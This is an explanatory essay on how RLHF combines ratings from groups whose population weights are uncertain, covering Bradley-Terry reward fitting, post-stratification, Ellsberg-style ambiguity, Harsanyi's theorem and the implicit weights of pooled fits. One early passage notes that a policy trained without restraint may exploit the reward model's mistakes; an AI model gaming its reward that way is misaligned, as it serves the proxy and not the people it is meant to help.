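# Aggregating human feedback when the right population weights of the raters are uncertain

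## How ratings become a reward, and where population weights enter

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for shaping how a language model behaves after its initial training on large amounts of text. People compare pairs of the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their verdicts, and further training makes the language model more likely to give answers that the second model scores highly. The rater pool is the people whose comparisons the developer collects, and the target population is the people whose preferences the developer wants the system to serve. The two seldom match. Where groups within them disagree, population weights set how much each group counts, using one non-negative number per group, with the numbers summing to one. Developers often have to train the model when nobody knows the right weights.

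### From comparisons to a reward

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example of a single piece of feedback from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to answers from many language models. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model replied "Jacob Zuma"; another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking for recent changes. The rater preferred the second answer. The feedback records only that preference, not how much better the answer was.

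To get from such records to a number for each answer, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that every response y to a prompt has a hidden reward r(y), and that the chance of a rater preferring y to another response y′ depends only on the gap between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

If two responses have equal rewards, raters are equally likely to prefer either one. If one response's reward is higher by 2, raters prefer it in about 88% of comparisons, and if it is higher by 4, in about 98%. Fitting the model means searching for the reward function that makes the recorded choices most probable, which is the one that maximises the sum of log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all the comparisons. In practice the reward function is a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs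 a single score.

The formula uses only differences between rewards, so comparisons cannot determine where zero lies. Adding 100 to every reward leaves every predicted choice unchanged. This is harmless with one reward function, but it matters more when two groups each have their own and someone wants to add them together.

The language model comes next. Seen as a policy, π, it gives each possible response a probability, and the obvious aim would be to make the expected reward as high as possible. But the fitted reward is an imperfect stand-in for what people want, and as Liu and colleagues explain, a policy trained on it without restraint may drift far from sensible behaviour and exploit the reward model's mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference model, π_ref, which is typically the same language model before this stage of training:

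maximise, over π: E[r(y)] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and τ is a positive number that sets how heavily that distance is penalised. The exact solution is a policy that gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/τ), which reweights the reference model's probabilities in favour of responses with high rewards. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, trains the policy directly on the comparisons without a separate reward model, but it relies on the same Bradley-Terry assumption.

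The trained policy favors higher-reward responses much more strongly when τ is small. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference model and one has a reward higher by 0.2. The trained policy gives the higher-reward response about 1.2 times as often as the other when τ = 1, and about 55 times as often when τ = 0.05. Because of this sensitivity, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that seemingly minor errors in the reward can become large in the policy.

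### One reward for everybody

These formulas don't include the rater's identity. The usual procedure treats raters as interchangeable and attributes their disagreements to noise around a shared truth. Halpern and colleagues observe that this has worked well on tasks where people largely agree. Collecting more comparisons averages out slips of attention, but if two groups want different things, it only measures their disagreement more precisely, and the fitted reward has to be some compromise between them.

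The composition of the rater pool determines that balance. Suppose group A gives response X a reward of 9 and response Y a reward of 7, while group B gives them 1 and 5. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters from A will prefer X about 88% of the time and raters from B about 2% of the time. In a pool with nine raters from A for every one from B, X wins 79% of the comparisons, and a single fitted reward ranks X above Y. With equal numbers from each group, X wins only 45%, and the ranking reverses. The ranking changes because of who was recruited, even though each group's preferences stay the same and nobody explicitly sets a weight. *PAFO* (2026), a proposal for fairer reward models, starts from the problem that the majority group usually dominates the training data, so a model trained on the full mixture tends to learn the majority's preferences.

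It seems better to have the weights in the open. Call a set of raters a group if it is acceptable to treat them as sharing one reward function, and write r_g for the reward function of group g and w_g for its population weight. The aggregate reward of a response is then

R_w(y) = Σ_g w_g · r_g(y),

the sum over groups of weight times group reward. The aggregate reward of a policy is the average of R_w(y) over the responses the policy gives. Pooled training does something looser than this, since it blends the groups' choices and not their rewards, but it too cannot avoid weighting them. A close relative of the formula appears in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), which defines a "utilitarian" aggregate reward as the plain average over labellers. That amounts to making every labeller a group of one and counting them all equally.

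Aggregating ratings requires choosing what to estimate. Liu and colleagues list an average utility, a subgroup's utility, a personalised utility and a "robust aggregate" as reasonable options, and regard the choice among them as the central statistical challenge. Whether the weights should match the make-up of a population at all depends on the raters' role, and *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three. In the extension model, raters apply the designers' own views on their behalf. In the evidence model, their answers are evidence about something else, such as an objective standard of harm or a community's beliefs. In the authority model, they represent the public, and their right to a say does not derive from the designers' wishes. If a majority and a minority have very different preferences, the extension model probably requires no further step, but the other two may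 require reweighting by group. The authority model is the most natural for an assistant that a broad public will use, and a pool of raters that doesn't represent that public is then a real defect.

### An example with three responses

The rest of the argument uses one small example. Groups A and B judge three responses to the same prompt. A loves X, but B can hardly stand it. A likes Y, and B finds it tolerable. Both groups are equally lukewarm about Z. Let w be group B's share of the target population, so that A's share is 1 − w, and suppose that, given the available evidence, w could be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5. These three values form the plausible set. (Estimates of who will use a system can easily differ by that much.) We assume that the two groups' rewards are on a common scale.

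| Response | Reward for A | Reward for B | Aggregate, w = 0.1 | Aggregate, w = 0.3 | Aggregate, w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 1 | 8.2 | 6.6 | 5.0 |
| Y | 7 | 5 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Z | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The aggregate reward of X is 9 − 8w, so it falls by 0.8 for every ten percentage points added to B's weight, w. The reward of Y is 7 − 2w, so it falls by only 0.2. The reward of Z doesn't change, because the groups rate Z equally.

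A developer who knew w could easily choose between X and Y, because X scores higher when B makes up less than a third of the population and Y scores higher when B makes up more. But a third is well inside the range of plausible values for w. At w = 0.30, X leads by only 0.2, the gap that a weak penalty turned into odds of 55 to 1 above. At w = 0.34, Y leads, so a small error in w could turn a model that nearly always gives X into one that mostly gives Y. From here on, the example leaves out the penalty to simplify the arithmetic. A policy is then a choice of one response, or a lottery over the three.

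### Risk, ambiguity and Ellsberg's urn

If a reliable source announced that the three values of w were equally likely, the developer would face risk, meaning that the probabilities are known. Without such an announcement, the developer faces ambiguity, meaning uncertainty with no single given probability distribution. The economist Frank Knight, to whom people often trace this distinction, meant something milder by "uncertainty" in 1921, as Machina and Siniscalchi (2013) point out in *Ambiguity and Ambiguity Aversion*. He meant that a probability lacked any objective basis, such as a symmetrical die or a long run of statistics, and he thought people would still form an estimate and act on it as they would on any other probability.

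Daniel Ellsberg, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, found a case in which many people do not act that way. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described choices from which no meaningful probabilities can be inferred, even approximately, although the people making them are reasonable and the choices deliberate. A convenient version comes from Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, who are critics of the literature that grew out of Ellsberg's paper. An urn holds 120 balls. Forty are black. The other eighty are red or yellow in unknown proportion. Somebody will draw one ball, and the decision maker may bet on its colour:

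| Bet | Black | Red | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| On black | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| On red | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| On black or yellow | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| On red or yellow | 0 | 10 | 10 |

People typically choose a bet on black over a bet on red, but a bet on "red or yellow" over one on "black or yellow". The usual explanation is that they prefer known odds. Black wins with probability 1/3, while red wins with a probability anywhere from 0 to 2/3. "Red or yellow" wins with probability 2/3, while "black or yellow" wins with a probability anywhere from 1/3 to 1.

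No single probability distribution P fits both choices, though each looks sensible alone. Every bet pays either 10 or nothing, so a person who acts on probabilities and likes money takes whichever bet is more likely to win. Preferring black to red then means P(black) > P(red). Preferring "red or yellow" to "black or yellow" means P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow). Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides gives P(red) > P(black), which contradicts the first choice. This holds however cautious the person is with money. The choices also violate what the statistician Leonard Savage called the sure-thing principle, that a payment common to both options should not change which one is better. The second pair of bets is the first pair with 10 added to each bet if the ball is yellow.

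Economists call the preference for known odds ambiguity aversion. It is common, though less so than its fame suggests. Oechssler and Roomets (2014), in *A Test of Mechanical Ambiguity*, reviewed 40 experiments with Ellsberg's urns and found that the share of ambiguity-averse subjects ranged from 8% to 93%, with a mean of 56.6%. They also tested whether subjects avoid the unknown colours because they expect the experimenter to have stacked the urn. Subjects hammered nails into a board themselves, and rubber balls bouncing down through the nails determined the mixture of colours, so not even the experimenters could know the odds. About 40% were still ambiguity averse, much as in a control group that faced an urn somebody could have rigged, so fear of trickery cannot fully explain the aversion.

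People differ in their attitudes to ambiguity. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets. One asset paid out with a known probability of 1/3, and the other two shared the remaining 2/3 in an unknown split. On average, the subjects were mildly averse to ambiguity. A model that included ambiguity aversion better explained the choices of 42.9% of subjects, while a model with one fixed set of probabilities did better for 44.8%.

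The form of the question also affects ambiguity aversion. *What I Disbelieve* (2026) found that only 6.4% of participants showed it when asked to grade their degrees of disbelief. Grading disbelief is quite different from betting, so this does not cancel the earlier results, but Machina and Siniscalchi report a similar effect when money is at stake. Aversion shrinks substantially, but does not vanish, when people price each bet separately instead of choosing between two. When the chance of winning is small, as in a bet on one colour out of ten, many people even prefer the urn with unknown odds, apparently hoping that the odds are better than they look.

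The developer's problem is much like the urn problem. A bet on black has an expected payoff of 3.3 whatever the mixture of balls, while a bet on red has an expected payoff between 0 and 6.7, depending on the mixture. Similarly, response Z has an aggregate reward of 5.5 whatever the value of w, while the reward for X ranges from 5.0 to 8.2. Unlike the mixture of balls, however, w is a share of people with conflicting interests.

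The main candidates are three rules. Averaging means choosing the policy with the highest aggregate reward at the expected population weights. Taking the worst case, also called maxmin, means choosing the policy whose lowest aggregate reward across the plausible set of weights is highest. Smooth ambiguity aversion means putting a probability distribution over the possible weights (a second-order distribution) and applying a concave function to the aggregate reward at each, so that a shortfall lowers the result more than an equal surplus raises it. The chosen policy is the one with the highest average result under that distribution.

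## Why the right weights are uncertain

Averaging, the worst case and smooth ambiguity aversion all need a set of possible weights. In the running example, B's share, w, could be 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5 by assumption. In practice, a developer has to get this set from evidence, which may leave w uncertain for three reasons.

When there are few raters, sampling error means that even a random draw will contain somewhat too many or too few members of B. Selection bias arises if the people who become raters differ from the rest of the population in traits that nobody measured. Finally, the developer may not have settled whether the system should serve its present users, the citizens of a country or everyone its answers affect. Better data can reduce sampling error and selection bias, but more raters won't settle whom the system should serve, because that is partly a question of value.

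### Reweighting an unbalanced pool

Some imbalances are easy to correct. Suppose A and B are age groups, which a census counts. A developer has 100 raters, 20 of them from B, and the census puts B at 30% of the population. Post-stratification, a standard technique in survey research, weights each rater by their group's share of the population divided by its share of the pool. Raters from B get a weight of 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5, and raters from A get 0.70 / 0.80 = 0.875. The 20 raters from B then count as 30 people, and the 80 from A count as 70.

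To use these weights in training, the developer multiplies each comparison's term in the Bradley-Terry sum by the weight of the rater who made it. If each group already has its own fitted reward function, the developer only needs to set w to 0.3 in the aggregate reward. In the running example, raising w from the pool's share of 0.2 to the census share of 0.3 cuts X's lead over Y from 0.8 to 0.2.

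Weighting makes the result noisier because the result depends more heavily on fewer people. By a common approximation, the effective number of raters is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here that is 100² / (20 × 1.5² + 80 × 0.875²), or about 94, so the loss is small. If only two of the hundred raters were from B, each would need a weight of 15, and the effective number would fall to about 20. If none were from B, weighting could not make the result reflect B's views.

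Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Annotator Bias in Training Data*, tested a version of this called Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR), which copies the labels of under-represented raters instead of weighting them. They took 3,000 tweets that many people had already labelled as offensive or not, and as hate speech or not. They then simulated two types of rater, equally common in the population. If p is the share of a tweet's labellers who called it offensive, type A calls it offensive with probability p − β and type B with probability p + β, within the limits of 0 and 1. They varied β from 0.05 to 0.3 and built four training sets from the simulated raters' labels. The last column of the table follows from this set-up, ignoring tweets where a probability reaches 0 or 1.

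| Training set | Labels per tweet from A | Labels per tweet from B | Expected share of "offensive" labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 6 | 6 | p |
| Unbalanced 1 | 6 | 3 | p − β/3 |
| Unbalanced 2 | 9 | 3 | p − β/2 |
| Adjusted | 6 | 3, each copied once | p |

With β at 0.3, the unbalanced sets should therefore understate offensiveness by about 10 and 15 percentage points. Eckman and colleagues trained a small language model, RoBERTa, on each set and measured the average gap between its predicted probabilities and the label shares in the balanced set. For offensive language, the gap was larger for both unbalanced sets and grew with β. The gap for the adjusted set was close to that for the balanced set and did not grow with β, so copying three labels per tweet removed most of the added error without new raters.

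The results for hate speech were less clear because it is rarer in the data, so type A's probability is often zero. With only the ambiguous tweets, where p lay between 0.4 and 0.6, the same pattern appeared for hate speech. On the full data, the F1 score, a common measure of how well a model gets yes-or-no answers right, barely differed between the four sets, so a developer who checked only that score would have missed the problem. The gap in probabilities matters more for RLHF, because a policy responds to the size of the reward and not just to its sign.

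PAIR worked under three conditions that are not guaranteed with real raters: a rater's type explained every systematic difference between raters, the developer knew every rater's type, and the B raters in the pool were a representative sample of all of B.

### Who signs up to rate

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers gave a recruitment company target distributions for age, gender, education and ethnicity, but the resulting pool was still far from those targets. In India, 69% of raters were men. In France, half had done at least some graduate study. People over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call, and they made up 12% of the American raters and 4% of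 the Indian ones. Everyone had to know some English, even to rate answers in Hindi or Portuguese, because the instructions were in English.

To repair this, Zhang and colleagues ran a second wave of recruitment and selected a subset of 2,215 raters that roughly matches each country on age, gender and ethnicity. This hardly changed the education figures. The share with some graduate study went from 50% to 48% in France and from 41.7% to 41.4% in the United States. Balancing a pool on some traits doesn't necessarily balance it on others. A developer could also weight by education, because the records include it, but there is no census data on patience with clumsy software or willingness to rate chatbot answers for an hourly wage.

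Post-stratification assumes that within each group the people who rate have the same preferences as the people who don't. It also requires the traits that define the groups to be related to those preferences. A survey of 15,000 people from the same project, with nationally representative samples from the same five countries, suggests that this second condition can easily fail. For everyday prompts, participants chose between answers that leaned towards different values, such as religion and tradition versus secular reason, or economic and physical security versus self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country, but differences between countries accounted for little of the variation. A developer who weighted raters by nationality could therefore match the world's population exactly and still account for very little of this disagreement.

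This is also a problem for the running example. Its groups are defined by their rewards, and census data doesn't show how many people strongly dislike X. Treating A and B as age groups was convenient, but a developer usually has to infer B's share from traits that predict its preferences imperfectly.

Weights also can't reveal a preference that no rater had the chance to express. Zhang and colleagues put the survey's prompts to 21 language models of the time and scored the answers on the same two scales of values. The models' English answers clustered at the secular and self-expressive ends, a region that held only 41% of the human participants. Comparisons are usually built from sets of answers sampled from a model. In sets of four, on average only 15% included a traditional answer and 30% a security-minded one. Asking a model for four answers "that represent diverse values" raised these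 figures to 60% and 53%. If raters who would prefer such answers aren't offered them, giving those raters more weight only increases the influence of their opinions on other differences between the answers.

### Weights that nobody chose

Even a pool with the right mix of people can give the wrong mix of comparisons, because some people rate far more than others. In Community Alignment, the median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. If every conversation counts equally, the busiest rater counts almost ten times as much as the median rater. Anthropic's older dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons is more lopsided, with 28 of its 115 raters supplying most of its about 170,000 comparisons.

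This can make post-stratification fail. If the 80 raters from A in the earlier pool make 30 comparisons each and the 20 from B make 10 each, B supplies 200 of the 2,600 comparisons, or about 8%. The weights of 0.875 and 1.5 raise B's share only to 12.5%, well short of the 30% in the census, because they correct for the number of raters in each group but not for how many comparisons each rater made. Dividing each rater's weight by the number of comparisons that rater made fixes this.

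Quality control can also change the weights.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, dropped the raters who gave the most inconsistent answers from two datasets of human feedback. This flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved the average rating by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

Dropping a rater means setting that person's weight to zero, so if members of B fail consistency checks more often, the filter lowers w even though nobody decided to lower it. But keeping everyone is not clearly better, because the answers can have two problems that no set of population weights can fix. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many inconsistent answers never reflected a preference, because people tend to answer even when they have no view. They also point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally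 supportive, so a flaw in the question can look like a conflict of values.

### Which population?

Even a developer who could measure everyone's preferences without error would have to decide whose preferences to add up. The Community Alignment project had two target populations. It tried to recruit raters who resembled the users of generative AI in each country, whereas its survey sampled whole nations. Both choices are sensible, but they give older people different weights wherever older people use AI less than younger people do.

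In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) treat the choice of population as something a developer has to declare. They argue that a whole population, a country and a subgroup define different quantities, even when the data come from a single survey. Of the 70 works they reviewed, 29 met their requirement of specifying both how a model should handle disagreement and whose measured preferences it should reflect. Their notation also lets a group's weight depend on the question. A group might make up 10% of a system's users but half of those who ask about pensions, so even choosing "our users" as the population may not determine a single set of weights.

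Users are a reasonable target because they have the most direct stake in the answers and a company can count them. But the system itself helps determine who they are. If members of B dislike X so much that they leave, their share of users falls, and the case for X looks stronger at the next round of training. Citizens are the more natural target if raters are meant to represent the public, as in the authority model described earlier, and a census counts them. A target of everyone the answers affect includes people who never use the system, such as a patient whose doctor consults it. This target is the hardest to measure because nobody has a list of such people.

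Designers sometimes choose weights for reasons other than population share. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao et al., 2026) studies how to spend a limited budget for human labels, using a method that lets the designer give extra weight to people who matter more for a given application. For a tutoring assistant, these might be users who prefer guiding questions to short answers. If they are 10% of the population and each gets double weight, their combined share rises to 0.2 / 1.1, or about 18%. Designers could use a survey to check the 10% figure, but not to establish that double is the right multiple.

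The three values of w in the running example could easily arise this way. B might make up 10% of the system's users, 30% of the country's adults and 50% of the people the system's answers affect. The developer may know all three figures exactly and still not know which to use as w.

### From evidence to a plausible set

For sampling error there is a standard recipe. Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues (2011), in *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities*, construct the set of possible probabilities as a confidence region around the estimated ones. Let ŵ_g be group g's share in a random sample of n people from the target population, and let there be K groups. The set contains all the weights that satisfy

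Σ_g (w_g − ŵ_g)² / ŵ_g ≤ χ² / n,

where χ² is the value that a chi-squared variable with K − 1 degrees of freedom stays below 95% of the time. The right-hand side is the radius of the set. In large samples, a set drawn this way contains the true weights about 95% of the time.

Suppose 30 of 100 randomly drawn members of the target population belong to B. With two groups, the χ² cutoff is 3.84, so the radius is 3.84/100 = 0.0384. The left-hand side is (w − 0.3)²/0.3 + (w − 0.3)²/0.7 = (w − 0.3)²/0.21. So w can differ from 0.3 by at most about 0.09, and the plausible set runs from about 0.21 to 0.39.

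That interval includes one third, where the ranking of X and Y changes, so a hundred people are too few to settle the choice. About 730 would be enough if B's share of the sample stayed at 30%. Sampling error alone would produce a range as wide as 0.1 to 0.5 only with a sample of about 20 people. A developer with a hundred random draws who still thinks w could be 0.1 or 0.5 must be worried about selection or undecided about the target.

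Splitting people into more groups enlarges the set. With eight groups, χ² is 14.07, so the radius is almost four times as large for the same number of people. The method also works only for a random sample. If a recruiter filled a quota of 30 raters from B, B's share of the pool carries no information about w.

Lambros and Melo (2026), in *Welfare at Risk*, show how badly the recipe can do when the sample comes from the wrong population. They simulated a policy that affects eight markets differently and asked how the worst-off quarter of people would fare. They then moved half the weight of the two markets that did best onto the two that did worst, as might happen when a programme expands to people in greater need. The average change for the worst-off quarter of this new population was −0.206. The old weights gave −0.091, even with no sampling error at all. To guard against this, they took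 the most pessimistic figure within a set around the estimated weights, and looked for the radius at which that figure was pessimistic enough in 95% of simulated samples. The table compares it with the radius that the chi-squared rule would give. (Their formula is χ²/(2n), because they define distance with a factor of one half; the set is the same.)

| People in the sample | Radius from the chi-squared rule | Radius needed after the shift |
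|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| 150 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 600 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The rule's radius is almost large enough for the small sample, because the allowance for sampling error nearly covers the shift as well, but it is far too small for the large sample. As the sample grows without limit, the rule's radius shrinks to zero, while the radius needed approaches 0.028. A developer who allows only for sampling error will therefore be misled more by a large unrepresentative pool than by a small one. Lambros and Melo recommend a radius about as large as the expected shift, plus a margin for sample size, but the expected shift has to come from outside the data.

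Developers can bring in outside knowledge by estimating how much of the population recruitment could have reached. Suppose the hundred random draws came only from people with enough English and enough patience with the software, and that such people make up 80% of the target population. Among them, B's share lies between 0.21 and 0.39. The sample gives no information about the other 20%. If none of them belong to B, w could be as low as 0.8 × 0.21 = 0.17, and if all of them do, it could be as high as 0.8 × 0.39 + 0.2 = 0.51. Few developers would find those extremes credible. Assuming instead that B makes up between 20% and 60% of the unreached gives a range of 0.21 to 0.43, which is much narrower but only as reliable as the assumption. The wider range is less likely to exclude the true w, but a range that is too wide creates other problems.

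A dispute about which population to target needs different handling, because a sample from one population doesn't show whether that population is the right target. The developer can work out a range of weights for each population that someone could reasonably defend as the target, then take the union of those ranges. If B's share is 0.1 among users, 0.3 among adults and 0.5 among people affected, the plausible set is those three points, or three short intervals around them if the shares are estimates. A value such as 0.2 is then outside the set, unless the developer also thinks a compromise between users and adults would be a defensible target.

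The 95% in the chi-squared rule covers only sampling error, not whether the developer has listed the right populations. Attaching probabilities to the list is also harder. A better survey could confirm or refute the claim that B makes up about 30% of a country's adults, and a statistician can say how likely that claim is. A 40% probability that the country's adults are the right people to count would have to mean something else, perhaps how far the developer is persuaded by the arguments for counting them.

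## Averaging over the uncertain weights

Suppose the developer does assign probabilities to the possible weights, including, however uneasily, to rival views about which population to serve. Averaging, the standard Bayesian answer, then follows from three premises:

1. At any given weights, the aggregate reward measures how good a policy is.
2. The developer has a second-order distribution over the plausible set.
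3. The developer wants the highest expected aggregate reward, so gaining a point at one set of weights exactly makes up for losing a point at another, equally likely one.

Write r_g(π) for group g's average reward over the responses that policy π gives. The aggregate reward is a sum of terms w_g · r_g(π), and the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so

E[Σ_g w_g · r_g(π)] = Σ_g E[w_g] · r_g(π).

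Only the mean weights appear on the right. The spread of the weights drops out, and so does any correlation between them. The penalty for moving away from the reference model doesn't contain the weights, so the same holds for the full training objective. (All this assumes that the policy does not itself change the weights, for example by driving members of B away.)

In the running example, suppose the three values of w are equally likely. Their mean is 0.3, where X has an aggregate reward of 6.6, Y has 6.4 and Z has 5.5, so averaging picks X. It would pick X by the same margin if the developer were certain that w was 0.3, or if w were 0 with probability 70% and 1 with probability 30%. In that last case, X's aggregate reward would be either 9 or 1, and Y's either 7 or 5. Anyone who thinks X's wider spread should count against it has to reject the premise that only the expected aggregate reward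 matters, as smooth ambiguity aversion does.

### The value of learning the weights

Uncertainty still matters for deciding what data to collect. A developer who could learn w before choosing would give X at 0.1 and 0.3, and Y at 0.5, for aggregate rewards of 8.2, 6.6 and 6.0. These average 6.93, against 6.6 for choosing X without looking, so learning the true share first is worth 0.33 points. The whole gain comes from the case where w is 0.5, because only there does the knowledge change the choice. In general, the value of learning the weights is

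E[max over π of R_w(π)] − max over π of E[R_w(π)].

The value of learning w can never be negative, since a developer can always ignore what a survey finds, although some ambiguity-averse rules can make a developer prefer not to know. It also grows with the spread of the possible values of w. If the three values were 0.25, 0.30 and 0.35, the mean and the choice would be the same, but learning w would be worth only 0.03.

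The same calculation shows which surveys are worth paying for. A survey that could establish only whether w is 0.5 would be worth the full 0.33. Learning only whether w is 0.3 would be worth nothing, because the developer would give X either way. If w were not 0.3, the two remaining values would still average 0.3.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Why should a weighted sum measure how good a policy is? The classic support comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, about a society that has to rank lotteries over outcomes. Suppose that every individual ranks lotteries by expected utility, and that society's ranking takes the same form. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is, which is a weak version of the Pareto principle. Then society's utility function must be a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant:

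U(y) = Σ_i λ_i · u_i(y) + c.

The proof starts from the fact that two lotteries that give everybody the same expected utilities leave everybody indifferent, so society's rating of a lottery can depend only on the list of those expected utilities. If a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility is the average of their expected utilities from the two, and the same is true for society. A function of the list that respects all such mixtures has to be linear, apart from a constant. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) points out that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, but several later proofs establish the result. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that small violations of the Pareto principle still lead to something close to a weighted sum.

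The theorem leaves the weights open. Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024), in *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, stress that Harsanyi's weights need bear no relation to how common each preference is in the population. Requiring equal treatment doesn't settle the matter either, because tripling someone's utility function and dividing their weight by three leaves society's ranking unchanged. "Equal weights" therefore means nothing until somebody fixes the scales. One way to fix them, which Brandl (2020), in *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism*, traces to Dhillon and Mertens, is to stretch each person's utility to run from 0 to 1 and then add. That is a substantive choice, and it needs axioms beyond Harsanyi's. (Harsanyi also had a separate argument for equal weights, from an impartial observer, which bears on concern for the worst-off.)

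A developer can cite Harsanyi's theorem for adding up group rewards, but not for setting w to B's share of users or of any other population. The theorem does give one reason to prefer averaging to its rivals, because an average of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum. A developer who averages therefore keeps to Harsanyi's conditions whatever the second-order distribution. The minimum of several weighted sums, or the average of a concave function of them, is generally not a weighted sum.

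### Where the probabilities come from

The premise that the developer has a second-order distribution is harder to defend, but averaging doesn't require the full distribution. Only the mean matters, so the developer in the example just has to judge whether B's expected share is above or below a third. If the possible shares are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the expected share is above a third when the probability of 0.5 exceeds the probability of 0.1 by more than one sixth.

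Without evidence about the weights, many people would weight the groups equally, but the result then depends on how the developer divides the raters. With two groups, B gets a weight of 1/2, and Y beats X by 6.0 to 5.0. The developer could just as well have split A into three groups, say young, middle-aged and old people who all share A's rewards. B then gets 1/4, and X wins by 7.0 to 6.5, even though nobody's preferences have changed and B has the same number of people. Treating every possible set of weights as equally likely doesn't avoid the problem, because B's mean weight is still 1/2 with two groups and 1/4 with four.

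For sampling error, data can largely cure this. Suppose the developer starts from one of these two uniform distributions and then draws people at random from the target population:

| Random draws | Members of B among them | Expected share of B, starting from two groups | Starting from four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 10 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.286 |
| 100 | 30 | 0.304 | 0.298 |

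After ten draws the starting point still matters, since X and Y tie at exactly one third. After a hundred it hardly does.

More draws don't help with the choice of population. If the developer finds users, adults and people affected equally defensible as targets, with B's share at 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, the mean share is 0.3 and X wins. A colleague might then point out that "people affected" covers two populations, those who act on the answers and those affected by other people's actions, and that B makes up half of each. Equal probabilities for the four candidates give a mean of 0.35, and Y wins by 6.3 to 6.2. A developer who averages over such a list should check whether other reasonable ways of writing the list would change the choice. If they would, the two options must be close in expected aggregate reward, here within 0.2 points, so the developer loses little in expectation by choosing either.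 The choice matters more to members of B, who rate Y 4 points above X.

### What a pooled fit averages

Fitting a single reward to the pooled comparisons does not compute the average, even if the developer has settled on the mean weights and recruited a rater pool that matches them exactly.

Suppose B makes up 40% of the pool. The aggregate reward favours Y, by 6.2 to 5.8. But with the same win rates as before (88% for X among A's raters, 2% among B's), X wins about 54% of the comparisons, so a reward fitted to them ranks X higher. B's preference is twice as strong as A's (a gap of 4 against a gap of 2), but because choice probabilities can't go below zero, X's win rate among B's raters is only about 1.3 times as far from 50% as it is among A's. On this pair, the aggregate reward switches to Y when B passes a third of the pool, but the pooled fit switches only when B reaches 44%.

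With more than two responses, the result also depends on which ones the developer offers for comparison. Halpern and colleagues give a proof that a pooled Bradley-Terry fit, given unlimited data and free to assign any reward to each response, ranks responses by their Borda score, the chance that a random rater prefers the response to a randomly drawn candidate. This holds because, at the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals the observed one, and a higher reward always means a higher predicted win rate. In the pool with 40% from B, X has the highest Borda score if X, Y and Z turn up equally often. If Z makes up half of the candidates, Y has the highest score, because Y beats Z more often than X does (64% against 59%).

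Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, derive the weights that a pooled fit implicitly gives to raters. They describe a response by a list of numerical features and a rater by a list of tastes, θ, one for each feature. The rater's reward for a response is the sum of features times tastes. Let d be the difference in features between the two responses in a comparison, so that d·θ is the rater's gap in reward. The best single list of tastes, θ̂, then satisfies

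E[σ(d·θ̂) d] = E[σ(d·θ) d],

where the right-hand side averages over raters as well as comparisons. If d has a normal distribution centred on zero, a standard identity called Stein's lemma replaces the extra factor d on each side with the slope of σ times the tastes. The result is that

θ̂ is proportional to E[k(θ) θ], where k(θ) is the average of σ′(d·θ) over the comparisons.

The slope σ′(z) equals σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which is the variance of a choice that goes one way with probability σ(z). It is 0.25 for an indifferent rater, 0.10 at a gap of 2 and 0.02 at a gap of 4. The pooled fit is therefore a weighted average of tastes that gives less weight to raters with strong preferences.

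As tastes grow stronger, k(θ) shrinks in inverse proportion, so the product k(θ)θ levels off. Raters with very strong preferences therefore keep a vote of fixed size, however much more they come to care. Aouad and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the fit ignores these raters in the limit. The paper's own example illustrates the fixed vote. If 70% of people prefer one response by 1 point and 30% prefer the other by M points, the pooled fit sides with the 70% however large M is. At M = 10, the response it favours is worse by 2.3 points on average.

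As a remedy, Aouad and colleagues propose choosing the reward function whose ranking agrees with the most recorded choices, without trying to match how lopsided those choices are. They call this the sign estimator because it uses only the sign of each difference in reward. It recovers the ranking by average reward if people's deviations from the average are symmetric, meaning that for each person who likes a response more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount. Two responses with the same average reward then each win half the time. Raising the average reward of one lifts its share above half, so the majority always prefers the response with the higher average.

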